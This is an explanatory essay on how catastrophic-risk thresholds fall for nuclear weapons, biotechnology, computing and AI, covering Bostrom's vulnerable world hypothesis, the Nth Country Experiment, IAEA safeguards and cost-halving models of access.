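# Exponential, low-threshold technologies and catastrophic risk, compared with nuclear weapons and AI

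## What makes a technology exponential and low-threshold

An exponential, low-threshold technology is one that improves by a constant factor in each equal period and that an individual or small group could use, without a state's resources, to cause grave harm. The label is descriptive and has no standard definition. Since 2000, engineers, arms-control scholars and philosophers have raised the concern that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe could grow very quickly. They first raised it about biotechnology and nanotechnology, and later about artificial intelligence (AI). Nuclear weapons have not spread in that way, and nine states have them more than eighty years after the first test.

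### The threshold and its rate of fall

A technology's threshold is the minimum money, material, equipment, skill, organisation and time an actor needs to cause a specified harm. An actor must meet all of these requirements, so cheap equipment is no use to someone who lacks the skill to run it. The binding requirement is the one that keeps out the most actors at a given time. It may be tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot get from written instructions.

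A threshold also depends on the harm in question. Almost any adult with a rifle can kill several people, but not a million. Here the harm is catastrophe, meaning harm on a global scale. Where a numerical cutoff is needed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets one at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people. A capable actor is a person, group or state that meets every requirement for causing such a catastrophe.

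An exponential technology is one whose performance or price changes by a constant factor in each equal period. The time a growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time, and the time a falling price takes to halve is its halving time. If a cost starts at C₀ and halves every T years, it is C₀ × 2^(−t/T) after t years and reaches a budget B after T × log₂(C₀/B) years. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. If the cost of a first bomb had halved every two years from 1945, it would have reached $20,000 by about 1985.

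Falling costs let more actors afford a given capability (the access effect), and improving efficiency lets an actor with a fixed budget achieve more (the performance effect). The threshold may still fall more slowly than the headline price, because the requirement that is getting cheaper may not be the one that kept actors out.

### Sorting examples by the two properties

| Technology | Threshold for grave harm | Rate of change |
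|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High | Slow |
| Firearms | Low, for harm on a local scale | Slow |
| Training frontier AI models | High | Fast |
| Computing | Low, for harm to machines and networks | Fast |
| Biotechnology | Falling, by a disputed amount | Fast |

Nuclear weapons are neither exponential nor low-threshold. Bostrom knew of no non-state actor believed to have owned one. Individuals have been able to get firearms for centuries, but a rifle bought today is not many times deadlier than one bought a generation ago.

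Frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, improve fast. Only a few very well-funded organisations can train one, but many more people can use one once it is trained. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious but otherwise average people (Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*). Whether AI is low-threshold therefore depends on whether "AI" means training a model or using one.

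That leaves computing and biotechnology as candidates for both properties, and computing is the one with the longer record.

### Why the two properties are not enough

Millions of people now own machines more powerful than any computer of the 1960s, and a few of these people release worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, but no catastrophe has followed. The computer scientist Bill Joy, who had worked on networks for 25 years, judged in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that runaway replication on a network at worst disables a machine or takes down the network. Networks have become far more important since, but in 2026 Amodei still considered cyberattacks much less likely to kill people than biological attacks, and thought defenders had a better chance of keeping up with cyberattacks.

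Computing has not been able to affect the physical world on a lethal scale. A small group can cause a catastrophe only if the effects of one act can grow far beyond the effort the group put into it. Joy thought self-replication was the feature that made this possible, and he contrasted it with explosives: "A bomb is blown up only once". A pathogen that passes from person to person multiplies without further effort from whoever released it.

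Most biological agents lack this feature. Chyba and Greninger (2004), in *Biotechnology and Bioterrorism*, distinguish contagious diseases such as smallpox and influenza from non-contagious ones such as anthrax. With a non-contagious agent, mass casualties still require specialised preparation and dispersal, so the harm depends on the attacker's skill. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and failed, although it had ample money and some scientific training. Claims that "biotechnology" is low-threshold need the same care as claims about AI, because the threshold for a local attack differs from the threshold for a pandemic, and we can infer little about one from evidence about the other.

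### The argument from Joy to Reid

The usual starting point is an essay that Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would require less of a weapon-maker than earlier technologies had. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were "effectively unavailable", and biological and chemical programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. The new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Knowledge alone would be enough, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also noted that governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit. These technologies are dual-use, meaning that they can be used for both beneficial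 and harmful ends, and markets drive their development regardless of military demand.

The essay is better as a statement of the problem than as a forecast. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within 20 years, but nobody had built one by 2020. He also didn't show that any small group could yet do what he feared, and he overlooked tacit knowledge when he wrote that "knowledge alone" would be enough.

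Christopher Chyba, an arms-control scholar then at Stanford University, and Alex Greninger left out robots and nanobots and considered only biology. They thought biotechnology posed a new problem because the methods that had contained nuclear weapons would not work on it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but that year there were six. Chyba and Greninger credit the non-proliferation regime, which could work because even the most accessible way of making weapons material was beyond non-state groups. Biotechnology has no comparable barrier. Legitimate researchers develop it openly, and its medical and agricultural benefits make its spread hard to stop, so the thresholds for enhancing or creating pathogens "will steadily drop". Chyba and Greninger foresaw a "banalisation" of the capacity for mass destruction, in which many ordinary laboratories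 would have it.

Their best evidence of speed is a pair of experiments. A team at the State University of New York took three years to synthesise poliovirus, publishing the work in 2002. A year later, a group in Maryland made a virus of comparable genome size in two weeks. The difference is striking, but the Maryland group had the most sophisticated techniques then available, so it shows only how fast the best laboratories were moving. A threshold depends on the least-equipped actor capable of the work, and the experiments don't show how fast that actor was moving.

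The exponential claim became explicit two years later, in Chyba's *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control* (2006). Chyba conceded that every technology since fire has been dual-use, but listed what sets biotechnology apart: exponential growth, the speed of its spread around the world, the possibility of agents that reproduce in nature, and growing usefulness to small groups or even individuals. The list includes both properties and the condition about scale. He compared biotechnology's growth with Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip roughly every 18 months. He reported that the speed of DNA synthesis increased more than 500-fold between 1990 and 2000, which is about nine doublings, or one every 13 months.

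Chyba also addressed a problem that Joy had passed over. Nuclear experts argue that experience of building weapons counts for more than blueprints. Chyba replied that the whole direction of development in biology is to automate procedures and package them so that people can use them without understanding them. His example was a ten-week programme in 2004 at which undergraduates with very little training did work that a senior observer called world-class. One observer's impression of one programme is weak evidence for such a broad claim. But the mechanism is plausible, and he had a precedent in "script kiddies", people who could not write a computer virus but released ones that others had posted online. He did not think biology had reached that stage, because a biological hacker in 2006 would still have had to be a sophisticated scientist.

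In the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Ali Nouri and Chyba argued that a technology so powerful and so accessible is new, and that Cold War arms control offers no good model for it. Treaties take too long to negotiate, and inspectors cannot watch a great many small laboratories the way they can watch a few large plants. Nouri and Chyba also noted that infectious disease was killing about 14 million people a year, while the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States killed five, and there had been very few other attacks. Restrictions that slowed medicine could therefore cause more deaths than they prevented. They added that a study of capabilities covers only part of a threat, because somebody must also want to carry it out.

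In *How synthetic biology could wipe out humanity*, a talk for a general audience, the writer and entrepreneur Rob Reid (2019) argued that a small group of people would kill everyone if they could. Nobody could, he said, until the Cold War, when the leaders of two alliances gained the ability, and the number of people who have it has stayed fairly stable since. The new development, he argued, is that this number is about to climb steeply, because exponential technologies make impossible things possible, first for one or two brilliant people and then for nearly everyone. He gave the example of draughts. In 1952, a person who wanted to play against a computer had to get hold of one of 19 copies of a particular machine and program it himself, whereas now he needs only a phone.

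Reid gives the clearest version of the argument, but with the weakest evidence. He showed that the price of DNA sequencing is falling, but sequencing only reads genomes, and cheaper reading does not by itself make it easier to make an organism. In his example, an attack that is only 0.1 per cent effective kills eight million people. That would be among the worst crimes in history, but Bostrom's line is about 150 times higher.

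### Easy nukes and the apocalyptic residual

Bostrom's paper, which appeared in the same year as Reid's talk, contains the most careful version of the argument. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, but a bomb needs fissile material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom begins by asking what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

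In this history, secrecy fails because Szilard cannot persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and others would make the discovery anyway. A ban on physics research would provoke speculation about its purpose, and some of the dismissed physicists would work out the answer. Governments could try to confiscate the ingredients, but glass and metal are everywhere. Bostrom's optimistic version has many cities burning and the survivors living under brutal policing, while in his pessimistic version order collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb. He concludes that humanity was lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

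Nielsen illustrates this luck by calculating that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 if bought as electricity at wholesale prices. The bomb was expensive because of the other steps in making it, and nobody could have known in advance that those steps would be so hard.

Bostrom draws the vulnerable world hypothesis from this thought experiment. It holds that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes that nearly everyone abhors, no mechanism reliably solves problems between states, and people have the full human range of motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy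 civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, and treats the two as ends of a continuum.

Bostrom classes easy nukes as a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. His other types fall outside the subject here because they involve powerful states with an incentive to strike first, many people each doing slight damage (as with greenhouse gases), or an unforeseen accident.

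The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive each use has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom imagines a weapon that takes a semi-skilled team of five people a year to make. If it is one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, and so would civilisation. But he would expect devastation within a few years if it is a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release, because one success anywhere is enough. A weapon that anyone can make need only destroy a city, because many people will use it. This is the one exception to the rule that a single act must reach catastrophic scale.

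Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean some 8,000 people worldwide. The exception would require their separate acts to kill 1.2 billion people, or about 150,000 each. The gunman in Las Vegas in 2017, one of the deadliest on record, killed about 60. Eight thousand such attacks would kill fewer than half a million people, far short of 1.2 billion, even though firearms are a low-threshold technology.

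Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many willing people a future technology would require. It might be one or many thousands. If the required number is equally likely to fall anywhere across three orders of magnitude, halving the number of willing people changes the outcome in about a tenth of cases, or about a twentieth if the range is six orders of magnitude.

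Bostrom multiplies the number of capable people by the fraction who are willing, which assumes that ability and motive are unrelated. That assumption deserves more scrutiny than he gives it. Amodei thinks the two may be negatively correlated today, since a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose. If he is right, fewer people are both able and willing than the multiplication implies. He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving expert skill to people who have the motive but lack the discipline. He thinks the best objection is that many violent people lack the patience for a project that takes months and do not want a weapon that might infect them. But he calls this flimsy protection, because ideologically driven groups do plan for years and the motive needs to arise only once. The small number of past attacks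 is consistent with both views, because attacks would be rare whether people lacked the motive or the ability.

### How fast the world approaches a Type-1 vulnerability

Bostrom's Type-1 definition describes a state of technology and doesn't specify how long the world takes to reach it. He allows that a dangerous technology may need special equipment and training when it first appears, and that there could be several years in which only experts in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening those experts would then allow time for other measures.

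The exponential claim is about how soon a small group can reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold starts at 1,000 times the group's resources. If it halves every year, the group reaches it in ten years, but if it halves every five years, that takes fifty years. Governments spent most of the 1990s negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and, as Chyba notes, ended without an agreement. At the faster rate, one failed negotiation of that length would take up nearly all of the ten years.

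Shovelain and Turchin (2018) model how the probability of catastrophe changes as technologies improve exponentially. The technologies become cheaper and so reach more agents (the access effect), and they also become more capable of causing a catastrophe (the performance effect). They find that the two effects together make the probability grow at least double-exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Such growth cannot last long because a probability cannot exceed one, and the result assumes that the technologies keep improving exponentially.

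A world can also become vulnerable all at once. Easy nukes would have arrived as a single discovery, with no price curve to track, and even experts can fail to foresee such a discovery. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. The danger is more tractable when a threshold falls by a steady factor, because people can see it coming if they measure the requirement that actually limits access to the technology.

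## Measuring the threshold, with nuclear weapons as the high case

To estimate how many actors could use a technology to cause grave harm, an analyst states the harm exactly, lists everything an actor would need to cause it, and estimates who has each item. She can then identify which requirement most limits that number.

### Turning a list of requirements into a number

| Requirement | What the analyst needs to find out |
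|---|---|
| Money | The full cost, including failed attempts |
| Material | Who makes it, who sells it and who watches the sales |
| Equipment | Whether ordinary laboratories or workshops have it |
| Written knowledge | Whether published sources are enough to plan the work |
| Tacit knowledge | How much practice the work takes, and who could teach it |
| Organisation | How many people must cooperate and keep quiet |
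| Delivery | How the harm would reach its victims |
| Concealment | How long outsiders would have a chance to notice |
| Time | How long the slowest step takes |

The estimate applies a weapon's requirements one at a time and counts the people who meet them all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people have the necessary training. Ten per cent of them, or 100,000, have access to suitable facilities. One per cent of that group can also get the material, which leaves 1,000 capable people.

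Material is the binding requirement, even though in this count the facilities step removed 900,000 people and the material step only 99,000. The facilities step removed more because it came first. A better test is to drop one requirement and see how many people would then qualify. Dropping the material requirement would leave 100,000 people, while dropping the facilities requirement would leave only 10,000, even if people outside the facilities could get the material as easily as people inside them.

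Now suppose that a good textbook raises the number of trained people to ten million. If nobody can get the material, the number of capable people stays at zero. If the only people who can get it are 1,000 employees who were already trained, the number doesn't change either. It rises tenfold only if the newly trained people have the same access to facilities and material as those trained earlier, which an analyst who multiplies percentages implicitly assumes.

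Requirements are also correlated. Suppose the analyst knows only that 0.1 per cent of all trained people can get the material. If she treats this as unrelated to facility access, she multiplies 1,000,000 by 10 per cent and then by 0.1 per cent, and gets 100. But if everyone who can get the material works in one of the facilities, the right answer is 1,000. Such overlap is common, because one employer often provides the training, the equipment and the material.

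A count of individuals who meet every requirement alone will be too low, because a group needs only one member with access to the material. But each recruit is also another person who might reveal the plan. If four of the estimates could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81, because the errors multiply. A sieve is therefore more reliable for finding the requirement that most limits the count than for producing a final number.

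### The Nth Country Experiment

For nuclear weapons, the harm considered here is one explosion in a city. That is far below Bostrom's line for a catastrophe, so the threshold for causing a catastrophe must be higher still.

Knowing how to design the bomb is an obvious candidate for the binding requirement. In the spring of 1964 Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, began a secret project to find out how much of a barrier this was. American analysts were worried at the time about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to build a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has pieced together what happened from heavily censored reports.

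The laboratory asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use computers, and their weapon had to be powerful enough to matter in a small country's foreign relations. Their managers expected the project to last a year, but it lasted three. It took about three person-years of work and ended in April 1967 with a hypothetical test. The project could have gone faster, but the physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was the more interesting problem.

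Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a weapons designer at Livermore, told them their bomb would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". Many people have since cited the experiment as proof that anyone with a physics degree can design a nuclear weapon.

In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) considers that use of the experiment unwarranted. The censors removed the passages that would show whether the design worked. In what remains of its own critique, the laboratory wrote that its detailed calculations disagreed with the physicists' figures and that the physicists' confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. Frank's remark reached the public as a recollection, and "the same order of magnitude" could cover anything from a very weak explosion to a very strong one. Wellerstein guesses that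 the bomb would have yielded a few kilotonnes at most.

Two documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 support the opposite view. In one, Frank tells officials that the experiment was a success. The other, a State Department announcement, describes the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". But Frank had worked on the project, the State Department official was advertising a briefing about it, and neither document gives a yield. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that good physicists could get most of the way to a design from open sources, though perhaps not to one they should have trusted.

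When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and said that these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The experiment did not measure the minimum ability needed to succeed.

The threshold also depends on the harm specified. Livermore was studying states, which would want a dependable weapon with a yield of a dozen kilotonnes or so. Wellerstein points out that a terrorist might settle for much less, as the weapons designer Ted Taylor argued in the 1970s. That would make the design requirement lower than the one Livermore tested.

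Even so, the method works well for measuring a single requirement. Livermore isolated design knowledge and let the physicists assume everything else, including a national treasury and a weapons industry. The result therefore gives almost no evidence about whether they could have built a bomb. As Wellerstein notes, designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with producing the fissile material, making the parts and assembling them without getting killed.

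### Knowledge that documents do not carry

Frank told officials that many people after the Second World War had believed the atomic bomb had a secret that a spy could pass to another country on a few sheets of paper. He accepted that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would agree that understanding was much harder to pass on.

He was describing tacit knowledge. The National Security Archive traces the classic account of it in weapons work to a 1995 article by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. People learn it partly from others who do the work. Weapons designers also rely on shared judgement, with senior colleagues reviewing what junior ones propose. Someone who has only the documents has no colleague to point out a calculation that looks wrong.

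The managers at Livermore designed the experiment to limit informal communication. They kept the physicists apart from the rest of the laboratory and made them put every question to the supervising committee in writing, because they feared that a surprised expression might give something away.

Testing is another source of tacit knowledge. Wellerstein argues that the hardest part of designing a nuclear weapon since 1945 has been becoming confident that it will work as expected. The Americans and Soviets gained that confidence from thousands of test explosions, which they used to correct their equations. A newcomer can read the equations but has no comparable test record to check them against.

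Tacit knowledge slows the spread of a technology because, unlike written instructions, it has to pass from person to person, and a laboratory can train only a few apprentices at a time. It is also hard to measure because it can't be counted or priced. The practical test is to give capable people all the documents and see where they get stuck. How much tacit knowledge matters in biology is disputed, and the answer may differ from the one for nuclear weapons.

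### Why fissile material is the barrier

In an appendix to the Livermore report, C. R. Henry estimated what an Nth country would have to spend. The major expense was producing plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a bomb (the other is highly enriched uranium). The plant would cost about $60 million to build at the prices of the time and about $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. It would use a hundred times as much labour each year as the entire design, which had taken three person-years.

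A billionaire could afford such a plant today, but he could not easily buy one, staff it and keep it secret, so producing the material also requires organisation and concealment. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that making fissile material gives off detectable emissions or needs large, visible installations. The weapon can then be assembled in a small laboratory that outsiders are unlikely to notice, so governments trying to stop proliferation monitor the material.

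Chyba similarly argues that inspections can be reasonably effective because every weapons programme must pass through a few industrial bottlenecks, unless it steals what it needs. A group that stole enough material would skip the binding requirement, and more actors can meet the remaining ones. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons design, thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was technically very capable and had a lot of resources.

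The inspections rest on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors visit, compare operating records with what they find, and install seals and cameras. In 2024 the IAEA applied these safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations. The job is large but limited, because people handle nuclear material in only so many places.

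The IAEA (2025) aims to detect within one month any diversion of a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb. Allison and Herzog report that the agency designs its safeguards for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion. Inspectors cannot physically stop a government from taking its own uranium, but the safeguards make it likely that other governments will find out in time to react.

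### Kennedy's forecast and the count since

France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960. In 1963, Kennedy spoke of 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, which would have meant the number doubling every five or six years. Chyba and Greninger counted eight or nine in 2004, and *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, 2026) lists nine. Growth from four in 1963 to nine in 2026 is a doubling time of about 54 years.

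The high threshold only partly explains why so few states have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that understand the entire process of making fissile material but have not built weapons. With the nine that have, the total is about 19, which is within Kennedy's range. His forecast was too high for the number of states that would choose to have the bomb, but it may have been about right, if too early, for the number that could build one.

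The threshold explains why no company, cult or criminal gang has a nuclear weapon, but not why those ten states have held back. Fear of detection, treaties, alliances and domestic politics probably all help. Some states also "hedge" by developing the technology legally under a civilian programme and putting off any decision about weapons. The record cannot show how much each factor contributed, because they all operated at once.

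Measuring a threshold by counting the actors who have done something can badly undercount those who could do it. In this case, it would miss about half of them.

### Smaller plants and secret suppliers

The threshold for states has fallen since the 1960s. Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, take up less space and use less electricity than the enrichment plants of the 1940s, so they are easier to hide. The Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan ran an illicit network that supplied centrifuge technology to other countries, including Libya. A government that bought from him could skip years of its own development.

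Safeguards also had weaknesses. Inspectors mostly missed a large secret programme in Iraq, which came to light in 1991, because they were checking the sites Iraq had declared. In response, states negotiated an Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA wider access in countries that agree to it. Safeguards failed in a similar way in Iran, which the IAEA concluded in 2025 had run an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

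Allison and Herzog count four clear cases of secret nuclear work uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. That is about one every eight and a half years, or one every 17 years excluding the two programmes that began before 1991. The count omits any programmes that remain undiscovered. But all four belonged to states, and none is evidence that centrifuges have put bomb material within reach of non-state groups.

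Iran also shows what happens when inspectors lose access. They had been visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before Israel began bombing the country's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025. The United States later joined the attacks. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and the IAEA had planned to inspect it the next day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the agency also could not verify the location of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

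The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The material is as hard to produce as it was before, but a state that has produced it has passed the main barrier, and outsiders can then only try to track where the material goes.

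### What AI could change

AI might help a state build a nuclear bomb in secret. Allison and Herzog expect language models to replace some of the skilled staff that such a programme needs, and possibly some of their tacit knowledge. Combined with 3D printing and other new manufacturing tools, this could reduce the visible signs of a programme. But analysts can also use AI to search satellite images for suspicious sites and trade data for suspicious purchases, and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes.

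Allison and Herzog model this as a race between two scores, one for concealment and one for detection. Detection starts well ahead, at 50 to 20. Concealment then grows quickly and levels off at 120, while detection improves in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade it only after a crisis. If G is the concealment score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a secret programme is

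0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × G)).

The chance is about 98 per cent when detection is ten points ahead and about 12 per cent when it is ten points behind. States begin secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. In a variant of the model, that rate rises to up to four times its starting value when concealment is far ahead of detection, because more states are tempted to try.

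The table shows the expected number of undetected programmes over ten years. "Better detection" means three large upgrades within six years instead of two modest ones.

| Concealment at first doubles every | Standard case | Better detection | More states tempted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

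Better detection almost eliminates the risk if concealment improves slowly, but makes hardly any difference in the standard case if concealment improves very fast. Allison and Herzog infer that if AI progresses very rapidly, governments would gain more from restricting the technology, or from giving states less reason to want a bomb, than from better detection.

These are illustrations rather than forecasts, and Allison and Herzog present them that way. The scores have no natural unit, and the assumption about how often states try strongly affects the results. A rate of 0.05 attempts a year means half an attempt per decade. Since the chance of detection never falls below 10 per cent, the expected number of undetected programmes per decade cannot exceed 0.45, however good AI becomes. The figure rises to 1.44 only because the model allows more states to try. The worst result therefore depends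 at least as much on a guess about motives as on anything AI does.

AI might not help so much. Allison and Herzog cite the political scientist Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have in the past. They reply that general-purpose AI is already so widespread that most states will have people who know how to use it. This addresses the concern about skills better than the one about hardware. In their own model, concealment is limited because AI can speed up design work far more than the production of material.

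The sieve gives the same answer, because AI mainly adds knowledge, and knowledge was not the limiting requirement. AI would matter most to a state that could already produce the material and wanted to hide the fact. Even the worst case in the table is one or two extra secret government programmes in a decade, whereas the worry about biotechnology is rapid growth in the number of capable individuals.

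### Few actors, large arsenals

A high threshold limits how many actors can cause a catastrophe, but not how likely those actors are to cause one. SIPRI estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including about 9,745 in military stockpiles for potential use. Russia and the United States held around 83 per cent of those. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads were on high alert, mounted on ballistic missiles. A large exchange between these arsenals might kill 1.2 billion people, though a single bomb could not.

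That outcome could happen without any leader wanting it, if a conventional war escalated or a government misread an accident as an attack. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, and both countries then took steps to avoid escalation. Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that leaders in the more authoritarian nuclear states may not receive accurate information in a crisis or act rationally on it.

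Governments can also see less of each other's arsenals than they used to. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) note that its expiry ended the official declarations that public estimates had relied on. They also estimate that military stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads in the year to January 2026, although part of that increase comes from reassessing Russian forces.

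None of this growth required a new nuclear state. Safeguards on fissile material make it harder for a tenth country to acquire nuclear weapons, but they do very little to limit the arsenals of the nine that already have them.

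## Measuring how fast the threshold falls, with computing as the case

The nuclear threshold falls so slowly that an estimate of it can stay useful for decades. In a fast-moving field, an estimate may be out of date within a year, so an analyst also needs to know how fast the threshold is falling. Computing is a good case to practise on because people have long had cheap computers and cheap ways to attack them.

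### Fitting a doubling time

An analyst can find a doubling time by plotting the base-2 logarithm of each measurement against its date. Each increase of one on the vertical axis is a doubling, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the number of doublings per year. With only two measurements, the doubling time is the time between them divided by log₂ of their ratio. The same calculation gives the halving time of a falling price.

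*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an AI model to classify images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell 200-fold in four years, halving every six months or slightly longer.

They also give separate rates for the two causes. The computation that AI chips deliver per dollar doubled about every 24 months, and better algorithms halved the computation needed about every nine months. The rates add, so the cost should fall by 1/24 + 1/9 halvings a month, or one halving every six and a half months. The two estimates nearly agree, which is some reassurance that neither is badly wrong.

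Two points cannot show whether a change is exponential, because a straight line passes through any two points. With more points, the analyst can leave out each one in turn to see how much the estimated growth rate changes, and can check whether the latest points have departed from the line. Small errors in the rate matter because their effect grows over time. A quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 100-fold in ten years, compared with 16-fold if it doubles every 30 months.

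Choosing what to measure is harder than fitting a trend line. Long price series for inputs are easy to find because suppliers publish their prices, but input prices, including those for DNA, are only indirectly related to harm. The cost of a task that an attacker has to complete is a more direct measure, and the cost of a whole attack in a realistic test is more direct still. The damage from real attacks is the most direct measure, but large attacks are rare and provide few data points.

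### When a falling price stops mattering

Suppose that an attack needs one item whose price is falling and several others whose prices are not. Its total cost after t years is

cost = a × 2^(−t/h) + b,

where a is the starting price of the falling item, h is its halving time and b is the cost of everything else. Let a be $1,000,000, h two years and b $50,000. The attack costs $1,050,000 at the start. After ten years, five halvings have cut the first part to $31,250, so the total is $81,250. It never falls below $50,000, however long an attacker waits.

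This would be hard to see in the early data. The total drops by 48 per cent in the first two years, which looks like a halving, but by only 28 per cent between the eighth and tenth years and by less than 1 per cent between the twentieth and twenty-second. A group with $40,000 could never afford the attack unless b also fell, but an analyst who assumed that the whole cost halved every two years would expect the group to be able to afford it after about nine and a half years.

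The two parts of the cost are equal after about 8.6 years. After that, the analyst learns more by tracking b, which may not fall smoothly. If b is mostly an expert's wages, a program that did the expert's work could remove most of b at once, and the analyst could not predict that drop from the other part's price curve.

### Who reaches a capability first

Falling costs produce an access effect and a performance effect together. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each spending a fixed sum on training AI models. As efficiency improves, everyone's models get better. The large investor reaches a new capability first, followed by the company and then the individual, but by then the large investor is well ahead again.

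Suppose a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, the upper end of what GPT-4 reportedly cost in 2023. If the cost halves every six and a half months, a company with $1 million can train it after 3.6 years and an individual with $1,000 after nine years. If only chips improved, the waits would be 13 and 33 years.

Defenders can use that time. A leading developer could search widely used software for weaknesses with its best model, and the software's makers could fix them before anyone with a weaker model found them. But if performance reaches a ceiling, smaller actors catch up. In some fields, a better model may not help defenders much. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-prediction model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one.

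The waiting times also assume that people can use only the models they train themselves. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can download a capability that cost the developer $100 million, and a thief can get the same capability by copying the parameters. The head start then depends much less on the price curve than on whether a few companies publish their models' parameters and how well they guard their computers.

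### From a price to a number of people

A cheaper attack is more dangerous because more people can afford it, and how many more depends on how wealth is distributed. Among richer people, wealth roughly follows a Pareto distribution, in which the number who own more than x dollars is proportional to x^(−α). *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe* (Shovelain and Turchin, 2018) uses an α of 1.59, a figure for the United States. With that value, halving the price multiplies the number of possible buyers by 2^1.59, or about three. If the price halves every two years, the number of possible buyers doubles every 15 months.

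A cost floor also limits how many people can afford an attack. Suppose that 1,000 people can afford one that costs $1,050,000. If the whole cost halved every two years, 247,000 people could afford it after ten years. If $50,000 of the cost stayed fixed and only the rest halved, about 58,000 could afford it after ten years, and the number would level off at about 127,000.

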